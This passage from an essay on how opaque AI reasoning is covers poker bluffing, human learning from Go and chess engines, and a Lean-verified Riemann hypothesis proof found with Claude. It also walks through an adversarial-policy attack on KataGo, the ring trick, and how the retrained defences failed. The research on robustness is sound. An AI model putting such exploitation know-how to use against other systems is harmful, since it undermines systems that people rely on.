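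The arithmetic shows that the bias would cost players money if they had it, but not that elite players bluff too rarely, that loss aversion is the reason, or that Pluribus won because of it. DW cites no data for the last three claims. Pluribus might have bluffed about as often as its opponents but picked better moments or better amounts. Professionals may also have trained themselves out of much of the fear of losing. A proper test would compare how often people and the program bluff in the same situations, and check whether the most loss-averse players bluff least.

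The example also shows that good bluffing needs no insight into human feelings. How often to bluff follows from the size of the pot and the bet, and a program can approach the right frequency by playing against itself and keeping the choices that win more money.

### The ring that Go programs miss

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a way to beat a top Go program, though ratings suggest people should hardly ever manage this. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public. KataGo did not change while the adversary played against it and learned what worked.

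In the method that worked, the attacker places a small group of stones and lets the program surround it, so that the program's stones form a closed loop. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside. The program does not detect the danger until it is too late, and loses the whole loop.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. A Go expert on Wang's team used the adversary's strategy to beat KataGo and another leading program when both were searching 100,000 positions per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally lose. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server.

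Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats both amateurs and professionals. No single rating can represent this cycle. KataGo is a good example of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, because it plays at a superhuman level but makes a blunder that a novice can learn to avoid from a short explanation.

Fixing the weakness was difficult. KataGo's developer set a small share of the program's practice games to start from positions with rings. The new versions defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat them. They also tried nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and finally a different type of network, the transformer, the type used in language models.

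| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Trick with two "gift" stones | 512 | 91% |
| More practice, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, by a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
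| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The fresh attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of its games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But a program that had learned to handle one kind of ring often failed on the next, even though the new rings look much like the old ones to a human player and are no harder to deal with.

The builders can describe this mistake exactly, but they don't know what causes it. KataGo's developer suspected that the usual type of network judges the safety of a group by a local rule that fails on large loops. The transformer is a different type of network and makes the same mistake, which counts against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent who tries to exploit the mistake.

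No human champion has faced a test like this one, because nobody can stop Lee Sedol from learning while playing him over and over until his worst habit appears. People may therefore have exploitable weaknesses that no opponent has had the chance to find. Even so, the ring shows that a program that is superhuman against ordinary opponents can be weak against an unusual one.

### What Go players learned

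Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to score each one:

quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97. A game counts as more novel the earlier it reaches a sequence of moves nobody had played before.

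The quality of Go players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move to depart from a known sequence was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain why players improved. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game is one that nobody has played before, which leaves players no memorised sequence to follow.

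*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence than timing alone that AI caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did.

The measure is partly circular, because KataGo grades players who now train with similar programs. Its grades could reflect a shared style as well as better play, and it has at least one serious blind spot. But it is so much stronger than any human in ordinary games that its grades are probably a good guide overall.

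Some of the change in style began before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network, and linked two points strongly if an extra stone somewhere on the board tended to change the prospects of both. This interdependence was stable until 2007, began to increase in about 2008, when Go programs were improving but still far from superhuman, and rose sharply between 2016 and 2019.

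People still find complicated positions hard. In balanced games, they make errors steadily more often through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the engines seem to keep a low error rate throughout. This fits the memory experiments on mental multiplication, in which people struggled most when they had to keep updating several things at once. Professionals seem to have learned more from the machines about entering complicated positions than about playing them without mistakes.

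### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The Go players learned by studying what the programs did. Schut and colleagues tried to extract knowledge directly from AlphaZero's network and teach it to people.

For a given chess position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at each step of each line. They then looked for a *concept vector*, a list of weights *v* that satisfies

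v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and z⁻ the activity on an inferior one. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Many vectors can satisfy this, so the method picks one whose weights are as small as possible in total, which makes most of them zero. The result represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives do. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.)

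Most of these vectors were useless for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on new examples than it did after training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's own, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

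Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
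| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which justified the extra move even though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, this weakness allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

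All four grandmasters improved, but four is a small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain could come from learning to expect strange moves. The puzzles before and after were also different, though the researchers assigned them at random. Some errors may not reflect a failure to learn. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

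The grandmasters received no description of any concept, and Schut and colleagues struggle to describe the concepts too. They call one "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of another have in common. If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, some of what they learned was probably tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. People can get better at a task humans find hard by studying a machine, even if nobody can say what the machine learned.

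### Tasks without rules or a score

AlphaZero could learn by itself because it had the complete rules, so it could play as many games as it needed and find out immediately who had won each one. Most human work lacks these conditions. A program can't run a hospital millions of times to see which decisions save the most patients, and people might disagree about how to score the results. Success at games is therefore weak evidence that machines will beat people at such work, even where people do it badly.

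Because games have a clear score, people can also test whether a strange move is good. Experts who doubted AlphaGo's move 37 could try it against strong opponents. If a program recommended an equally strange economic policy, it might take decades to tell whether the advice was good, and other events would make the policy's effects hard to isolate. Without a quick, reliable test, people would have to judge the advice by the reasons for it, so it would matter far more if those reasons were opaque.

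Mathematics is partly like these games. It has exact rules, and a computer can check whether a formal proof follows them, but a mathematician has no opponent to beat and no short list of legal moves to choose from.

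## Computer-checked proofs that mathematicians cannot yet follow

To check a proof, someone has to confirm that every step follows from what came before. Mathematicians have always done this by reading, and they are not very reliable at it, because a single wrong step can ruin an argument hundreds of pages long. Computers now check proofs far better than people do, and they have also begun to find them. In November 2026 a mathematician and an AI model proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics, with an argument that nobody could yet explain from beginning to end.

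### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs and a program for checking them. It is the most popular such system among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives the main reason to use Lean as Mathlib, a shared library of theorems that anyone can cite without proving them again. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code.

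To prove a theorem in Lean, a user first writes it as a statement, which Lean displays as a *goal*. Each line of the proof must then prove the goal or replace it with simpler ones. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) begins with the theorem that 2 = 2. A user who isn't ready to prove something can type "sorry", which makes any goal disappear without proving it, so a finished proof must not contain it.

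The theorem that 2 + 2 = 4 takes a little more work. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, and it defines addition by two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + next(m) = next(n + m)

Since 2 is next(1) and 1 is next(0), the rules give

2 + 2 = next(2 + 1) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = next(3) = 4

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks steps like these against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. The kernel's designers wrote it by hand and know what each part does.

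Writing proofs in this form used to take people a very long time. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 AI models learned to write such proofs. That September, Anthropic announced that one of its models had turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

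### What a passed check leaves open

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) (Xena is his blog):

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors?
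3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Even when a computer checks the proof, people still have to read the formal statement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this error because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass the check and seem to establish more than it did.

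In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the middle of the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

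Even a statement that isn't meant to mislead can be too long to check easily. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of them.

Computers can mostly settle the other three questions. Buzzard's own machine couldn't handle compiling the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. A tool called Comparator checks that the code proves the intended statement without redefining any of its terms. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. A proof can be run through several kernels, which are very unlikely to all share the same flaw because different people wrote them in different programming languages.

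A passed check also doesn't verify any prose that comes with the code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, did not correspond to the written proof. The theorem is true, but Lean had never checked the argument that a mathematician would have studied in the paper.

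### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only on one line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to the expected number.

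Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. The new proof also covers a generalised version, which deals with primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive contains 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The archive had practically no comments to guide a reader.

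The people who maintain Lean and its library confirmed the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" and answers all four of Buzzard's questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and several kernels accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, given the usual assumptions of set theory.

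The wording of the hypothesis was not tailored to the proof either. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) wrote it more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

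So the hypothesis is true, but reading the proof is another matter. At one line a second, a person would get through 28,800 lines in an eight-hour day:

17,000,000 lines ÷ 28,800 lines a day ≈ 590 days

Reading the proof at one line per second would take more than a year and a half without a day off, and understanding a line takes far longer than a second.

News reports also mentioned 250,000 pages. Maier explains that this is the length of a prose version, not of the Lean code, and that Alpöge had drafted that version with Claude but decided not to publish it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said this length surprised him more than the proof did.

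Alpöge's note does give the general idea, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the relevant passages at length. The argument derives from one Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about counting points on curves. Stepanov used polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point, as (x − 5)³ is zero three times over at x = 5. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every point on a list, the list can have at most 100 points. More repeats at each point would lower that limit.

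Repeated zeros can be found by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge had found a simpler setting in which a substitute seemed to work, and he steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the primes. Claude then suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have √X links, or about a thousand for primes up to a million.

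Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. On 22 November nobody, including him, could explain the whole proof. Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The proof had almost no opacity of mechanism, since anyone could inspect any step, but a great deal of opacity of reasons.

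### Attempts to digest the proof

A long proof can still be understandable. The Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is long, but according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), it follows a well-known exposition from 1995, which number theorists can read. Most of the Lean version's lines spell out details that an expert would take for granted.

Much of the Riemann proof was like this too. Volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. But deleting everything that the final theorems never used would have shortened the proof by at most about 8%, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

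On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition, and it proves exactly the same theorems. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. At one line a second, a reader would now finish the compact edition in less than three working days.

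Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming that each page of prose matches about 59 lines of Lean, as in the original. The same rule gives about 5,100 pages for the readable edition, which proves the same theorems, so the true length of a written version is unknown.

People have also been writing explanations. Within two days Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI models. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and reduces that inequality to thirteen claims stated in classical terms, none of which it proves. On 30 November McBurnett listed two later efforts, a 45-page outline by Rubinstein of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that states exactly which steps it takes on trust. On 1 December hundreds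 of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports.

All this has made the proof less opaque in under two weeks. But AI models drafted much of the new prose, and no kernel can check it, so an explanation might read well and still misdescribe the Lean proof.

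The four colour theorem is a less encouraging precedent. Mathematicians later formalised its proof, which removed any remaining doubt about the result, but the proof still relied on checking cases by computer. The Riemann proof looks more promising because most of it was theory that experts already know, and a rewrite could shorten it by more than 99%. A chess endgame tablebase has no similar redundant material to remove.

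On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a proposed proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written its 940 pages without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year. About eight hours later he added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. According to McBurnett, some ninety people and their AI agents then translated the manuscript into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so the manuscript assumes what it sets out to prove.

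Masullo's manuscript, written for people to read, doesn't prove the theorem. The proof is in Alpöge's archive, which hardly anyone could read. Checking 940 pages is the kind of long, exacting work that people do badly, and machines helped do it in days when referees might have taken years.

### Breadth, search or new ideas?

The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years, and few mathematicians expected a proof soon. In October 2026 Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said on a podcast that AI still couldn't tackle the problem and suggested that people and machines together might make further progress around 2050. The neuroscientist Tony Zador recalls this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and tries to work out what the AI had that people lacked.

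Zador kept hearing mathematicians say that proofs found with AI range over more areas of mathematics than human proofs do. To test this, he used Claude to compare five proofs written in Lean. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof were found with AI. People found the other three, which are Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Lennart Carleson's proof of his 1966 theorem about waves, and the proof of a 2023 result in combinatorics by Tao and three others.

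He divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers, then assigned each Lean file to a field based on its name and the names of the results in it. He first measured the effective number of fields in each proof. A proof whose steps are spread evenly over four fields scores 4, while one with nearly all its steps in a single field scores only a little over 1, even if it touches many others. He also measured the share of links that join steps from different fields, where a link means that one step uses another.

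The Riemann proof ranked first on both measures, covering 12 fields, with 29% of its links crossing from one field to another. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the map came entirely from automatic analysis of text and code. He also had to sort the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs more roughly than the others, using only file names.

Five proofs are too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the problem. Perhaps any proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to draw on many fields, and there is no human proof to compare it with. The map also counts all the groundwork in the archive, which a human author would mostly have cited in a line or two. Running the same analysis on Sernau's compact edition would show whether the breadth comes from the argument or the groundwork.

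Tao's first reaction, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), was that the proof appears to use the full power of two large modern areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Few people could hold all that in their heads, since mastering one part takes most of a career, whereas a model can train on the literature of every field.

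Zador's own explanation is that Claude searches, much as Deep Blue did, since every theorem already follows from the axioms and a proof is a path through a vast tree of possible arguments. Searching matters, but the comparison makes it sound too mechanical. With only ten options at each of a hundred steps, there would be 10^100 possible arguments, far too many for any computer to go through, so something has to pick out the few worth trying. AlphaZero is a closer parallel than Deep Blue because its network suggests promising moves to a search. In this case Alpöge, who worked with Claude for months and chose the direction, did some of the picking.

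Whether the proof contains new ideas depends on what counts as a new idea. Zador says that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. But Alpöge, who knows the field well, had not seen a chain of √X theta lifts used in place of repeated zeros, and he thought it would astonish other mathematicians. It seems fair to call that a new idea made from old concepts.

Breadth is therefore the best supported of the three, though breadth alone doesn't produce proofs. Nobody has shown that a model can invent a concept that a whole field then adopts. François Charton, an AI engineer at Axiom, told Physics World in May 2026 that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" (*AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026). There is also no accepted test for theory building, because it takes years of use to show whether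 a definition is good.

### AI proofs that people can follow

Some proofs produced with AI are readable. On 20 November Tao ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. All three were by Alpöge and AI, two of them with other mathematicians. The first, about idealised fluids without friction, had a proof written for human readers. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations, had a technically readable paper with a clear general strategy, but it still needed proper writing up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

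Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis keeps the zeros of the zeta function a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they can occur, rather than putting them all on a single line. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

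Experts understood that proof within two weeks. It worked by uncovering hidden connections between existing concepts, although they had expected any proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Experts already knew some of its techniques, which Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, and this helped them understand it.

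The proof of Erdős problem 1196 is shorter still, at less than a page. The problem, one of hundreds that Paul Erdős left behind, is about a generalisation of the prime numbers and had been open for 60 years. In spring 2026 Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement and got back a correct proof. Erdős had framed the problem in terms of probability, and the mathematicians who tried it had started from there, but the model took a different approach. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University thought the proof worthy of "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God keeps the most elegant proofs.

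In this case, neither the length nor the difficulty of the argument can explain why people missed it. A shared starting point seems to have held them back. If so, the problem was mildly human-hard, since its difficulty came from a habit that people could have dropped at any time. We can't tell from one problem how common this is.

The quasi-Riemann and Erdős proofs are successes that people chose to write about. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer sample in *First Proof Second Batch*. In May and June 2026, they tested four AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. Each problem had a human solution of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. About 30 experts graded the AI solutions without knowing which system had written them.

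For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable proof. For two more, experts thought an attempt might be repairable with substantial work. No system made real progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. On three problems the systems' arguments differed from the human ones, and one of these arguments, about equations with random terms, impressed the referees.

The experts complained that the solutions tended to explain routine parts in meticulous detail but rush the hardest steps, sometimes offering only a reference to "standard arguments". This made the solutions opaque where readers most needed an explanation. Some solutions to another problem reused wording from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it.

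The test was harder than a random selection of research problems would have been, because Abouzaid and colleagues first tried the problems on several leading models, none of which solved any of the final ten. The results are also six months old. The best system the team could use was GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the failure in metric geometry shows what AI could not do in June 2026.

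### The proof and the model that found it

The proof of Erdős problem 1196 fits on a page and any number theorist can explain why it works, but it is still unknown what happened inside GPT-5.4 Pro that led it to abandon the usual framing.

The same will be true of the Riemann proof even if mathematicians come to understand it completely. They will then know why a chain of √X theta lifts works, and Alpöge already finds that length natural in hindsight. But they still won't know which internal steps led Claude to suggest the chain, because finding out requires studying the model's weights and activity rather than number theory.

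Human discovery is similarly opaque. Abouzaid and colleagues cite the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who regarded mathematical creation as largely unconscious. Mathematicians have never needed to know how people come up with their ideas, because others could check the finished proof.

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so an opaque author does not make the theorem any less certain. The checkers still took precautions against harmful code in the proofs. Before Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof on his own machine, he put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code might in theory do anything, including delete his files. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the kernels on an inert copy that could not execute hidden instructions.

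### Is an unreadable proof worth having?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *After Math* (2026), written about the Navier–Stokes result, that such a proof is an answer to the problem and not a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which is a valid chain of steps that a machine could check, from an intelligible proof, which conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could construct a very long chain of steps without first seeing why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible.

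*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that mathematicians value proofs partly because a proof lets them see for themselves that something is true. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean verified a proof of it is relying on a kind of testimony.

Henry Cohn, a mathematician who has worked on sphere packing, thinks answers are useful but the aim is to understand, because people who don't understand a subject can't tell which question to ask next. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) says that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". As an example from human mathematics, he cites Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about adding whole numbers. Cohn argues that even if the proof were valid, it would have had little influence, because the mathematical community has never been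 able to fully understand it.

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "proof". If a proof has to be intelligible, then the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved on 21 November, although nobody had a good reason to doubt it. The more substantial claim is that a bare certificate is worth little, and the evidence on that from the first ten days is mixed.

Mathematicians have published many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". As Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the proof made all of these theorems unconditional at once, without anyone having to understand it. But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so few will have changed their minds about those theorems.

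A stronger reply to Cohn is that others have already built on the proof, even though mathematicians cannot yet explain it. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the announcement, Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number systems beyond the ordinary whole numbers, although the extension still depends on three published theorems that nobody has formalised as part of it. Cohn could fairly answer that another AI company did this with its own machines, and that it did not improve human understanding.

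Tao is more interested in what mathematicians do with such results than in whether they count. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, he urged his colleagues to value being first with a proof less and *digestion* more, meaning explaining the proof, refereeing it and eventually finding the right proof to replace it. In a post of 3 September, Tao (2026) argued that the Navier–Stokes problem mattered less for its direct use in physics than for the advances that work on it could lead to. He warned that an AI solution of the wrong kind could spoil the problem as a source of those advances.

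How mathematicians earn credit is a large part of the difficulty. Cohn notes that they get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that a new proof traditionally earns.

Others are more hopeful. Buzzard, who said that nobody knew why the theorem was true, writes in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that he is extremely excited about the future of mathematics. Alpöge expects the proof to become drastically simpler, and the Lean and Mathlib communities assume that it contains new ideas for others to explain. Yates compares it to AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison has some force, because Go professionals got better after they began studying the programs' moves. But they could try out a strange move the same day, whereas the computer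 scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas of the Riemann proof will take years.

The first two weeks favour the optimists on this theorem. But the Riemann hypothesis is a very unusual case, because every number theorist wants to know why it is true and anyone who explains it will become famous. Most AI proofs will get much less attention. The Lean community answered Buzzard's four questions for Alpöge's proof in one day, but five weeks after OpenAI released its October papers, nobody had answered them for many of those papers.

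## Theoretical arguments about whether the opacity must last

The shortened Riemann proof and the ophthalmologists who learned from a network show that opacity can shrink. Some theorists argue that part of it must remain, because human minds are too limited or because the explanations people want can't exist. Others expect capable minds to arrive at similar concepts, which could make machines easier to understand as they improve.

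### Processes that nobody could follow

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined a kind of opacity that no disclosure can remove. A process is *essentially opaque* to a knower if the knower's nature makes it impossible to know all the elements that matter.

Humphreys was thinking of computer simulations, whose steps are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. The same applies to a large neural network, which may use billions of weights to produce a single word.

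However, the definition covers only elements that matter, and people can disagree about which ones do. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may count a step as part of a proof's justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. He also quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts. So knowing every step isn't enough for understanding, and it often isn't necessary, since someone making tea needs to know only the water's temperature.

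Essential opacity may also matter less after a theoretical advance. Humphreys's critics Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss suggested that mathematicians might one day solve exactly some equations that now require simulation. Humphreys agreed that the opacity would then disappear. People could use the exact solution instead of the old simulation, which would remain as hard to follow as before.

### Why a complete explanation can't be short

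*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives an argument that doesn't depend on how fast people can read. It treats a model as a rule *f* that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as anything from which a reader could work out an output for every input. The model's Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes *f*.

1. Suppose an explanation gives the same output as the model on every input.
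2. The explanation and the model then compute the same rule, so a program that carries out the explanation also computes the model.
3. By definition, no program that computes the model is shorter than K(f).
4. The explanation may be in some other notation. Converting it into a program for the reference computer takes a translator of some fixed length *c*, which is the same for every model.
5. The explanation therefore has at least K(f) − c bits. Any shorter explanation gives the wrong output for at least one input.

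The argument is sound, but an explanation that is wrong about one output may be good enough. Suppose a program labels every number of up to 1,000 binary digits as odd or even, and is right about all of them except one, picked at random. An exact explanation has to specify that number, which takes about 1,000 bits. The explanation "it tells odd numbers from even ones" is far shorter and is wrong about one input in 10^301.

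Short programs can also be useless as explanations. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, so a program that repeated its training with the same random numbers and then ran the finished network would reproduce it exactly. That program would be much shorter than AlphaZero's weights, but reading it would hardly help anyone understand why AlphaZero chose a particular move. No general method can calculate K(f), so nobody knows how long the shortest exact explanation of a given network is.

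Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related inequality that takes the AI's performance into account:

L + length of a complete explanation ≥ C, apart from small terms

- L, the quantity behind perplexity, is the average of −log₂(probability that the AI gives to the right answer).
- C is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right answer from the question.

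The inequality holds because a complete explanation gives the AI's probabilities, and about L more bits are then enough to pick out the right answer. The explanation and those extra bits together form a program for the answer, so on average their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. If C is 10,000 bits and L is 1,000, a complete explanation needs at least about 9,000 bits.

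Suzuki and Wang conclude that in a complex environment, a good AI cannot have an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. For a chatbot, the inequality gives this conclusion little support. A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so C is never much more than the length of a typical answer. If a typical answer is a page long, the inequality rules out only completely faithful explanations shorter than about a page.

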